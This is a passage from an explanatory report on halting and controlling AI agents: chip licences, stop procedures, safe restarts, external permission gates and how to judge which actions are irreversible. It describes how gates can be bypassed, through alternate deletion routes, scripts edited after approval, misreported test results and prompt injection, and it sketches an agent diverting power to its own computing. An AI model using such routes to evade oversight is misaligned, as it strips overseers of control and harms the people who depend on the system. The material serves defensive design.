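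*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, calls this permission an operating licence. A security module on the chip would check that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, is genuine and up to date, and that the chip has a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The issuer would sign each licence with a private key. The chip would hold only the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one.

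*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares this mechanism with Secure Boot, a common feature of personal computers that checks the firmware's signature before the machine starts. The mechanism could limit what an unlicensed chip can do instead of stopping it completely.

The quickest version would use firmware alone. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that survives a loss of power. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three features. But the control would depend entirely on a few components, which an attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat.

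Petrie's embedded off-switch spreads the control across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each new chip. Each block works as follows:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authorising body.
3. The authorising body returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
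5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing some small task that the chip needs, such as routing data.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about one in 10²⁵. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

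Having 10,000 blocks on a chip makes physical tampering difficult. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of doing this for all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so the design could still succeed if an attacker unlocked a few chips.

A flaw in the blocks' shared design, or a stolen signing key, could defeat them all at once. Petrie suggests including several kinds of block, one of which uses no cryptography. That block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorising body, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. A hundred licences over five years would reveal at most half the secret. An attacker who had kept them all would still need to guess about 25 bits to forge another. This would take around 34 million (2²⁵) attempts, or about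 a year at one attempt a second.

Petrie would protect the signing keys by requiring several independent parties to approve their use and by using different keys for different batches of chips. Losing the keys would be as serious as having them stolen, because every chip that depended on them would stop for good. The authorising body would therefore need to keep backups of them in several places.

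These licences switch a whole chip on or off, and cannot single out one agent among a thousand customers' jobs. A design called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, could enforce narrower rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a second processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else and can inspect all the information and instructions that pass, with a sealed enclosure around both. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne consider building such features into new hardware, retrofitting them, or relying on changes to firmware and software.

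Some of the components are already in use. CNAS reports that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, and that some commercial products already use hardware licences. Fist (2024) describes a November 2023 demonstration in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. But CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design such features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. It estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the features.

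In October 2026 Perez still described licences enforced by the processor as a proposal, and found no AI law or standard in force that covers this site. Someone could also add a hidden way around the licence check during manufacturing. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique for verifying chips gives enough protection, and recommended combining several.

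Chips already sold are also a problem, because nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip, and an owner who wants to avoid control has good reason to refuse a firmware update. Unlicensed chips would therefore stay in use for years after licensed ones went on sale.

The power to withhold licences can also be abused. A government could use it to shut down a rival country's data centres, and a manufacturer could use it against a customer in a dispute. Shared control of the signing keys would make this harder. In a second publication, CNAS (2024) notes that on-chip controls can be desirable or undesirable, and gives a desirable example in Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the customer's own security and privacy.

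Even a perfect chip licence would be too slow to stop the database agent. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down legitimate users. At 20 actions a minute, the agent could take 28,800 actions in a day. Chip licences are better suited to stolen or smuggled hardware, and to projects that need many chips for months.

### How a stop can do harm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to rest under control, but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

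An escalator slows down gently in an ordinary halt, but its emergency stop takes effect immediately and can throw riders off balance. An abrupt halt can be much worse in a chemical plant, where material may be hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. Cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that the operators wanted to prevent. They have to shut the plant down in a set order, for example by stopping the flow of ingredients while the cooling keeps running.

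For the database agent, a category 0 stop would revoke every key at once. A category 1 stop would finish or reverse the current step before revoking the keys. A category 2 stop would block all changes but leave the agent connected, perhaps so that staff could question it. The executor should carry out the controlled part of a stop, following steps that people wrote beforehand. If the model carried out that part, a misbehaving agent would get extra time with working keys.

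A halt can also harm people who depend on what the system was doing. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover, and people have no other supply in the meantime.

Operators therefore need to know beforehand what minimum service must continue and what will provide it. Suppose the database agent also adds storage as orders come in. If the company halts it during a sale, the databases could fill up within hours and reject new orders. A fixed rule that adds storage whenever a database is 80% full would let the shop keep taking orders until the company could restart the agent.

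### Halting a migration halfway

Suppose the company has told the agent to move its orders from an old database to a new one, one region at a time. For each of ten regions, the agent copies the orders, redirects the shop's website to the new database, compares the two copies and schedules the deletion of the old one, which the administrator has approved. The head of operations orders a halt when the migration has reached this point:

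- Regions 1 to 4 have moved, and the old database will delete its copies of them at 2 a.m.
- Region 5's website already sends orders to the new database, but the comparison has found 300 older orders missing there.
- Two sub-agents are copying region 6.
- The agent has asked the provider to enlarge the new database and has not had a reply.

The order of the cuts affects how much staff can repair. A reasonable sequence is:

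1. The executor refuses all further requests from the agent and its sub-agents, and the provider revokes their keys.
2. Staff cancel the deletions due at 2 a.m., the only pending work that would destroy data.
3. Staff save a copy of the host program's memory, including its list of unanswered requests.
4. Staff shut down the agent's host program and those of its sub-agents, then confirm from the databases' logs that no further requests have arrived.

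The first cut prevents new changes without stopping the databases, so customers can still place orders. If staff had started with the host program's server, they could have lost the only list of unanswered requests. This sequence assumes the executor works. If the agent may have found a way around it, the company should cut every site it can reach at once and accept that the repair will be harder.

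Staff should preserve the evidence before they start repairs, since each repair changes it. They need copies of the agent's instructions and conversation, the model version, the agent's requests and the replies, any notes or files it saved, and a snapshot of both databases. They should store these where neither this agent nor its replacement can alter them.

Next, staff have to settle the pending calls. The request to enlarge the new database may have succeeded, failed or never arrived, and the lack of a reply does not show which. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it is safe to retry an action only if there is evidence that it did not happen, repeating it has no further effect, or the receiving service can recognise and ignore a duplicate. For example, a repeated request to set the size to 500 gigabytes does no harm, but a repeated request to add 100 gigabytes could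 add another 100.

Region 5 is the hardest part. Staff can complete the move by copying the 300 missing orders into the new database, or reverse it by switching the website back to the old database and copying over the orders placed since the switch. Reversing it is a form of compensation, a new action that offsets an earlier one, and compensation can fail too. For example, if a few orders reached the old database after the switch, both databases may have given the same number to different orders.

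*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes automating this kind of reversal. The system would return the agent to a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of its state, and run a compensating action for each change the agent had made since. Every tool would have to provide a way to offset its own effects, where one exists. The paper describes automated reversal as the most demanding of its six ways to intervene in a running agent.

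Region 6 is simpler because the old database still has all its orders and staff can delete the partial copy. The company reaches a safe state when every region has one complete database receiving its orders, no scheduled job will delete anything, and no program still holds the agent's keys. The migration is unfinished, but staff can leave it that way for a week.

### What to check before restarting

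An agent's latest checkpoint may not be fit to restart from, even though it is the obvious choice. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then an experimental edit that fails a required check. Reloading the latest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit. The paper argues that a recovery system must judge a saved state together with the next action, and be able to stop or ask for review.

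Even a sound checkpoint may no longer match the rest of the world. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tested five systems that save and restore agents, using 347 benchmark tasks and restoring each run from a randomly chosen checkpoint. They found five kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch after restoring | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something the agent needs, such as its files | 67.2% |
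| The restored parts came from different moments | 28.2% |
| The outside world had changed since the checkpoint | 11.4% |
| The agent took a different course when it repeated its work | 67.7% |
| An outside action had happened but the restored agent had no record of it | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could change a task's outcome, so these figures are not rates of actual harm. The last figure is probably too low for agents in business use, since few of the test tasks involved outside services. The system that saved the whole virtual machine, including files and memory, avoided the first two kinds of mismatch entirely but could not restore anything outside the machine.

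For the database agent, the last mismatch could mean making the same change twice. If the host program records each action after taking it, a halt between the two steps would leave the action unrecorded, and the restarted agent would repeat it. Recording the action first could instead make the agent skip it, because a halt between the steps would leave a record of an action that never happened.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources, trying both acting before recording the action and recording it first. They deliberately interrupted each workflow between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 cases, and recording first did so in 93. These rates apply only when an interruption occurs between the two steps, but they show that changing the order doesn't remove the problem. Fixing it requires support from the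 outside service, which could, for example, number each request and refuse to carry out the same number twice.

Vague references in the agent's notes cause errors too. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on when the agent read them. Suppose the database agent's plan is to delete every backup older than ninety days. If the agent restarts two weeks after the halt, the plan will cover two more weeks of backups than the administrator approved. The plan should list the backups by name, and the administrator should approve it again.

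The model's servers can also keep traces of the work before the halt, because they may save time by storing intermediate calculations from a conversation in a key-value cache. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 25 of 63 audited cases, cached calculations from an abandoned course of action changed a protected decision, even though the new request no longer contained the abandoned text. This can happen only if the server keeps the same session open, so staff should restart the agent in a new session.

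Before a restart, staff also need to know why the halt was necessary and whether they have fixed the cause. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July without fully understanding the cause. Staff should then account for every sub-agent, copy and scheduled job, issue new keys, and compare the databases with the agent's list of finished work.

They can return the agent's powers in stages. It might first get only the read-only key and report what state it believes the migration is in. If its report matches the databases, it could get the maintenance key for one region, and later for the rest. According to Perez, Anthropic also restored access to Fable 5 in stages, and only after training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs, to block the method the government had cited for bypassing the model's safeguards.

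### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model without the developer's involvement. The developer then controls none of Perez's six sites. It can ask a hosting website to remove the files, but this does not affect copies already downloaded. The vetoed California bill S.B. 1047 reflected this limit, since the "full shutdown" it required covered only copies under the developer's control.

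Whoever runs a copy of an open model can still halt that copy. If the database company ran one on its own servers, it would control the servers and the model's output as well as the host program, and could stop the agent without asking a provider. It would also be safe from a sudden withdrawal like the one in June 2026. But the company could halt only its own copy, and if someone else used the same model to attack companies, no single party could halt every copy.

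The remaining places where the system can be halted are controlled by other people. A cloud operator can close the attacker's account if the model runs on its machines, and a target can reject the attacker's requests, as Hugging Face did. Neither can shut down a model on hardware that the attacker owns. Chip licences might eventually make that possible, but the CNAS proposal concentrates on data-centre chips, so it would miss a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The cryptographic restriction that Fist describes works only while unauthorised users don't have the weights, so it can't help after an open release.

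## How recommending is separated from executing

Halting the database agent cannot restore a backup it has already deleted, so the gate and the executor have to control the deletion before it happens.

### A deletion from proposal to record

In a separated design, the agent's proposal to delete every backup older than ninety days goes through four steps:

1. Propose. The host program turns the model's output into a structured request. The operation is "delete" and the target is a list of 14 named backups.
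2. Authorise. The gate looks up the company's rule for deletions and the results of the latest backup tests. The rule requires a person's approval, so the gate holds the request and shows it to the administrator. If she approves, the gate checks the rule and the tests again and issues a permit.
3. Execute. The executor checks that the permit is genuine and matches the request, then deletes the backups.
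4. Record. The gate and the executor write the request, the approval, the test results and the outcome to a log that the agent cannot edit.

The gate has to get the test results directly from the backup system. If it took them from the agent's request, the agent could get a deletion approved by misreporting them.

| Component | What it reads | What it holds | What it can do to a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
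| Model | Emails, tickets, files and query results, some written by strangers | No credentials | Propose a deletion |
| Host program | The model's output | Read-only key | Pass on the proposal |
| Gate | The request's fields, the rules and the backup tests | The key that signs permits | Permit, hold or refuse |
| Executor | The request and its permit | Maintenance and deletion keys | Delete it, given a valid permit |

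A stranger's email might lead the model to propose a harmful deletion, but the model cannot carry it out because it doesn't have the key. The executor, which does, reads only a few fixed fields. Some of the stranger's words could still reach the gate, for example in the name of a backup or in the agent's stated reason. The gate should therefore check names against the provider's own list and ignore the reason. The administrator will probably read the reason, and it could mislead her, which is a separate problem.

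### Why the gate lies outside the model's context

A model's context is all the text it reads when producing an output. The company could put its gate there, by telling the model to check the backup tests and ask permission before any deletion. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) explains that this is weak because instructions about an agent's tone and its actions reach the model as the same kind of text, with no reliable signal to tell them apart. An attacker's text can also override such a gate, as it can any other rule in a prompt.

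Xi is mainly concerned with a less hostile situation, in which companies often edit an agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-description) while their auditors want a stable record of what it does. If one prompt contains everything, an edit to the tone might change the agent's actions, so the company has to test those actions again. Xi's design puts the persona in a loosely governed domain and execution in a strictly governed one. Structured work orders go into the strict domain and status summaries come back. The underlying data stays in the strict domain, though some may leave with its sensitive parts masked.

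According to Xi, a single domain could apply different rules to different kinds of change, but it would need labels for those changes, a gate outside the model's context, and an audit record that survives edits to the persona. In Xi's view, its builders would then have done more work to rebuild the same separation. The argument supports an outside gate for almost any agent, but a second domain only for some. Xi recommends a second domain where several people share an agent, its actions need auditing, and its persona changes often.

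Xi tried the design in a pilot system for financial firms and repeated the main checks with coding agents running on five models. Crossing between the domains added less than 0.2% to the total running time. Xi also found that the persona did not affect execution in a version of the pilot from before the separation, but only because nobody had connected the two. A later developer could have connected them without breaking any rule.

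The pilot asks for approval once per task. Tool calls within the task still go through access and data-leak checks, but nobody approves each one. If the database agent worked this way, approval to "reduce the storage bill" would also cover a deletion that the administrator had never considered, so an irreversible action needs its own approval.

### The reference monitor

This kind of gate is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that a legitimate user might write a program to take it over. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. This component checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism:

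- It must always be invoked. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction turned off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

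*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes a related weakness. Operating system services often could not identify the program that had called them, so they acted with their own broad permissions instead of the caller's narrow ones. Security engineers now call this the confused deputy problem, and an executor can have it too. If one executor serves both the database agent and a finance agent, and requests carry no proof of who sent them, the database agent could have it delete the finance records.

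The size condition counts against using a second language model as the gate, because nobody can test a model's response to every possible request. A gate made of fixed rules can be simple enough to test fully. The database agent has six tools. If the gate also distinguishes three backup test results (passed, failed or missing) and four states of approval (none, valid, expired or issued for something else), an engineer can test all 72 combinations. A second model could still help if it can only refuse requests or send them to a person, because its mistakes would then never release an action that the fixed rules block.

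Anderson also warned that a failed test attack does not show that a system is secure, because the result depends on who the attackers were. The reference monitor relies on other measures to establish who each user is. Someone who steals the administrator's login can approve any deletion, even when the gate works as designed.

### How a gate fails

An agent can bypass a gate if it has a second route to the same result. The stray token at PocketOS provided one, and a command shell often does. Other routes are harder to spot. For example, cloud providers commonly delete backups automatically after a set number of days. If the agent can use its maintenance key to shorten that period from 365 days to 90, the provider will delete backups older than 90 days without a deletion request. A gate that checks only for the delete command will miss this. Engineers should start from the result they want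 to prevent, list every operation that can cause it, and have the provider accept those operations only from the executor.

A gate is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit its rules, and it may not be if it runs in the same process or on the same machine as the agent. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate for AI agents with a local mode that typically runs this way, and says the guarantees are the same as in other modes. That is doubtful for an agent that can run its own code, which might be able to alter the gate's memory or files. Faramesh also has a shadow mode, which records what the gate would have decided without enforcing it. This is useful for testing new rules, but if someone forgets to turn it off, the gate will not block any actions.

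Even with a sound gate, the action that runs can differ from the one that was approved. For example, the agent might edit a clean-up script after the administrator approves it but before the executor runs it. An unchanged action can also become dangerous after approval, for example if the newest backup fails its test an hour after she approves deleting the old ones.

### Binding an approval to one action

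To prevent this, the approval has to describe a single action precisely enough for the executor to detect any difference. The table shows what the approval for the 14 backups might contain.

| What the approval fixes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The operation and all its settings | The agent adds a setting that also deletes linked copies |
| Each backup's permanent identifier | A label such as "oldest" comes to mean a different backup |
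| The test results behind the decision | A recent backup fails, and the deletion goes ahead anyway |
| The version of the company's rules | The company tightens a rule, but old approvals still work |
| An expiry time | The agent uses the approval weeks later |
| A number valid for one use | The agent repeats the action |
| A digital signature | The agent writes its own approval |

The expiry time matters because a deletion can become unsafe after it is approved. Suppose the chance of this is 1% each day. The deletion then has a 26% chance of becoming unsafe before a 30-day approval expires, but only about a 0.04% chance before a one-hour approval does.

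Faramesh shows how software can bind a permit to a specific request. The software rewrites each request in a standard form, with fixed field names and order, and leaves out the model's explanation. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that form changes. The permit contains this hash, the version of the rules, a fingerprint of the system's state and an expiry time. The executor rejects a permit that does not match.

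The standard form lets the gate treat two wordings of the same action alike. But if the rewriting drops a setting that the executor acts on, a harmless request and a harmful one can have the same hash. The executor should therefore build its command from the standard form and never from the model's original request. The fingerprint of the system's state should cover only the facts that the decision depends on, because a fingerprint of the whole database would change with every new order and cancel every approval.

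In Faramesh, a person's approval becomes a new fact, and the gate evaluates the request again instead of releasing the action directly. The gate can still refuse if, for example, a backup failed while the administrator was deciding.

### How well Faramesh's fixed rules work

Faramesh permits, defers or denies each request, and denies or defers it if the gate itself fails. The same request under the same rules and in the same state always gets the same answer, so an auditor can replay an old decision to see why the gate made it. But a rule that wrongly allows a deletion will allow it every time, and Faramesh is designed not to assess whether an agent's plan makes sense.

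Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, tested the system on a single computer with artificial requests. Half of the decisions took no more than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61. The database agent makes a request every three seconds, so the delay would hardly slow it. Fatmi also tried to get around the gate by calling tools directly, reaching them through different software, and reusing an old permit for a new action. Each method failed in all 10,000 tries.

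Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with this. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9987 for tests that included deliberate bypasses. Taken literally, that means 13 in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to test requests that never receive a permit. That would explain it if blocked attempts counted as failures, but the definition counts only attempts that ran.

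The tests also used an executor built to require permits, and Fatmi lists executor compliance as an assumption. A real company would have to put such an executor in front of every tool. A single old script with its own deletion credentials could bypass the system, and a laboratory test would not reveal it.

### The Organizational Control Layer

Refusing bad requests can leave useful work undone. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that can revise each action an agent proposes, as well as approve, block or escalate it.

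The control layer was tested in 50 simulated price negotiations between an AI seller and difficult buyers generated by a language model. Some buyers invented personal crises to force the price down, some tried to obtain the seller's bank details, and some planted instructions to extract data or refunds. Others refused to say what they wanted or wasted time. The seller opened at $180 and had a private minimum of $90, while the buyer could pay at most $120. In the baseline, the system carried out whatever the seller's model proposed. With the control layer, an $85 offer was raised to the $90 minimum.

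In the best-known results, from the runs with GPT-5.4, the share of negotiations with at least one unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%. Valid success, meaning a deal that broke no rule, rose from 12% to 96%. The baseline had closed deals in 94% of negotiations, so the layer barely changed how often the seller reached a deal, but many more of those deals followed the rules.

A separate set of runs compared simpler controls, each on the same 50 buyers.

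| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Rules in the prompt only | 98% | 2% |
| A check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| A gate that only allows or refuses | 0% | 62% |
| The control layer without corrections | 0% | 60% |
| The full control layer | 0% | 94% |

Writing the rules into the prompt did not help, but the difference between 94% and 98% is only two negotiations, too few to show that it made things worse. Refusal alone eliminated the violations, and correcting the requests saved most of the deals that refusal would have lost. ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns company policies into checks, also let no violations through, but with one retry allowed after each refusal, it reached valid deals in 60% of negotiations, compared with 100% for the control layer in the same test.

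As with the 50 SWE-chat sessions, finding no violations in 50 negotiations is consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. The gate also seems to enforce much the same rules used to score violations, so we would expect a low rate. The tests provide little evidence about harms that nobody had written a rule for. Shi and colleagues note that indirect wording might get past the checks. They do not report results for each type of buyer, so we cannot tell how well the layer handles planted instructions. They controlled only the seller and did not test buyers who adapt. A buyer who worked out that the layer raises every low offer to $90 could hold out for $90 each time.

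With GPT-5.4, corrections also reduced the seller's average reward (profit above the minimum, less a small charge for each round) from 26.95 to 18.39. Shi and colleagues say rule-breaking had inflated the earlier figure. But they also found that the uncontrolled seller did slightly better in markets where the buyer's limit was close to the seller's minimum.

Prices are also unusually easy to correct, because there is a nearest acceptable number. A request to delete the company's only good backup has no similar correction. If the gate deleted fewer backups instead, it would be choosing an irreversible action that nobody had proposed or approved. It should return the request with a reason and treat the agent's next proposal as a new request.

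### The Simplex architecture

Replacing a bad offer with a safe one resembles the Simplex architecture from control engineering, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, and a simple, verifiable controller that performs less well. A decision module lets the complex controller run while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety, and switches to the simple one before such a recovery becomes impossible. Engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance, and the ground-collision system in F-16 fighters is an example. It leaves the pilot in control until the last moment when a recovery would still work, then rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and hands control back.

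For the database agent, the simple controller could be the fixed rule that adds storage as a database fills up. Suppose a database can fill by at most 1% of its capacity a minute, the rule needs 10 minutes to add storage, and the decision module checks every 5 minutes. The rule must then take over by the time the database is 85% full, or the database could fill up before the new storage arrives. Until then, the agent can manage storage in any way, without anyone having to understand its reasons.

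Simplex works only while the system can still return to a safe state. A change in storage moves the system towards danger gradually, but deleting the last good backup makes that return impossible in one step. The decision module would have to check the deletion before it happened, as a gate does. The same limit applies to the *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It offers human review before an AI decision takes effect and a fallback that restores the system's earlier state afterwards, but only the review is available for an irreversible decision.

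### Oracle AI, tool AI and Scientist AI

An older proposal is to remove the executor and build systems that only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined such systems, which they called oracle AIs, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They considered ways to control an oracle, including physical isolation, limits on its contact with people and attempts to shape its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Its answers affect the world through the people who read them, so an oracle with goals could choose answers that advance those goals.

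Armstrong later proposed a way to remove that incentive, the counterfactual oracle. Suppose the company asks an oracle how much storage it will need next month. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism seals the answer so that nobody reads it. Trainers score the oracle only in those cases, by comparing its prediction with what happened. The oracle then gains nothing from influencing its readers, because nobody reads the scored answers. The method suits predictions but does not work for questions such as which backups to delete, because trainers cannot score that advice unless someone follows it.

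In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very capable AI could work as a tool that shows its recommendation with the reasons and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, calculates and displays the best route, but the driver decides whether to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a plan can have far more consequences than anyone could read. The tool would have to select which ones to show, and doing that well would require a model of what its users care about.

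Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a Scientist AI that would have no goals in the world. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. It would consider several theories instead of committing to the most likely one. In the backup example, the most likely theory might be that the recent backups are sound, with a probability of 95%. Deleting the old ones would then carry a 0.01% risk of losing data. But there might also be a 5% chance that the backup test is faulty, in which case the risk is 60%. The overall risk would then be about 3%, which is 300 times the estimate of a system that considered only the most likely theory.

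Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. This could help a gate handle cases that fixed rules do not cover. But the guardrail would not meet Anderson's third condition, because the estimate would come from a large trained network.

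An oracle's lack of tools is a structural safeguard, which an engineer can check by inspecting the system's connections. A Scientist AI's lack of goals would be a behavioural safeguard because it would come from training, so someone would have to establish that the training had worked.

### The pressure to connect AI to tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only answer will lose out to agents. Waiting for a person to carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so companies will remove the person. Agents should also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to read, compute and try next learns more than one that waits for questions. A company can make the change without a new model by writing a short program that carries out the answers and returns the results to the model.

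He has turned out to be largely right. Coding assistants that once suggested lines for a programmer to accept now edit files and run commands. However, *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that engineers use AI in about 60% of their work but can fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks. That gap may shrink as models improve, so it is weak evidence that people will keep reviewing what AI systems do.

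A company can separate recommendation from execution and still use agents. At 20 actions a minute, the database agent finishes a job of 1,000 actions in 50 minutes. If the administrator spent half a minute approving each action, the job would take more than nine hours. If only two actions are irreversible and each waits 15 minutes for her approval, the job takes 80 minutes, or less if the agent can do other work while it waits. This slows the work much less than using an oracle would, provided the company can tell which actions to hold for approval.

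Branwen's point about learning has a similar answer. An agent can choose its own reading, calculations and experiments inside a sandbox without needing the deletion key. The answer is weaker for skills that an agent can learn only by acting in the real world, such as negotiating with suppliers.

Competition could still lead the company to weaken the approval step. Once the administrator has approved 500 deletions in a row, the company will be tempted to approve the next ones automatically. The executor would still hold the deletion key, but unless the fixed rules could recognise a bad deletion, the agent would again be deciding which backups to delete.

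## Deciding which actions are irreversible enough to hold back

Holding back only irreversible actions keeps an agent fast, but few actions are either fully reversible or fully permanent. How much people can undo depends on how soon they notice, what the repair costs, who bears the loss and what backups exist. Definitions such as the one in *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, leave open how costly a repair must be before an action counts as irreversible.

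*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, based on how far each can be undone. R0 actions change nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, a further step can produce an acceptable equivalent of that state at a known, limited cost. Recovery from an R3 action needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort, and R4 actions are irreversible. The table applies this scale to five actions.

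| Action | What people can do afterwards | What determines the loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Restore a copy | Whether a copy exists, and how old it is | R1 with a complete copy, R4 without one |
| Send a message to a customer | Send a correction | What the customer did before the correction arrived | R4 |
| Pay an invoice | Cancel the payment if the bank has not processed it, or ask for a refund | Whether the recipient is honest and still has the money | R2 if a refund is certain, otherwise R3 or R4 |
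| Publish a password | Change the password | Who copied it, and what they took before the change | R4 |
| Open a valve | Close it | What flowed out, and where it went | R3, or R4 if the damage is permanent |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must have the authority to do so without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The last condition puts a message to a customer in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

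Small technical differences can change how reversible an action is. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and then restored it, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting.

A company may accept a loss that someone else bears. It can decide that a $50 cancellation fee is acceptable, since it pays the fee. But if the agent sends one customer's address to another, the first customer bears the loss, so the company's willingness to accept it should not lower the action's class.

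### When a review is worth its cost

A review should prevent more loss than it costs. The company should hold an action for review when

chance that the action is wrong × chance that the reviewer catches it × unrecoverable loss > cost of the review.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the database agent's proposed deletions is wrong, the administrator catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a wrong deletion loses data worth $500,000. Reviewing a deletion then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $400, so a five-minute review that costs $5 is clearly worthwhile. For a mistake that costs $200, such as deleting a report that someone can rewrite in an afternoon, the same review prevents an average loss of only $0.16. At these error and detection rates, the review is worth $5 only if a wrong deletion would cost more than $6,250.

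Only the unrecoverable part of the loss counts. If a backup that the agent cannot reach would restore everything except the last few hours of orders, the loss might fall from $500,000 to $5,000. The review would then prevent an average loss of $4, so it would no longer be worth its $5 cost. A reliable way to undo an action can therefore replace a review of it.

Reviewing actions before they run can also block useful work. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline tests. In some sessions, a simulated user had to confirm actions and approved only those the task had asked for. Five models each ran 27 of these sessions, and none caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in only 7 of its 27 sessions (26%), compared with 94 of 234 sessions (40%) without a defence. With so few sessions, the size of the drop is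 uncertain.

### Unknown error rates and extreme losses

The company rarely knows how often its agent is wrong. With $500,000 at stake, a $5 review is worthwhile unless fewer than one deletion in 80,000 is wrong. To be 95% confident from the agent's record alone that the error rate is that low, the company would need about 240,000 deletions in a row without a mistake. A run of 500 good deletions doesn't justify dropping the review, because it is consistent with an error rate of 0.6%.

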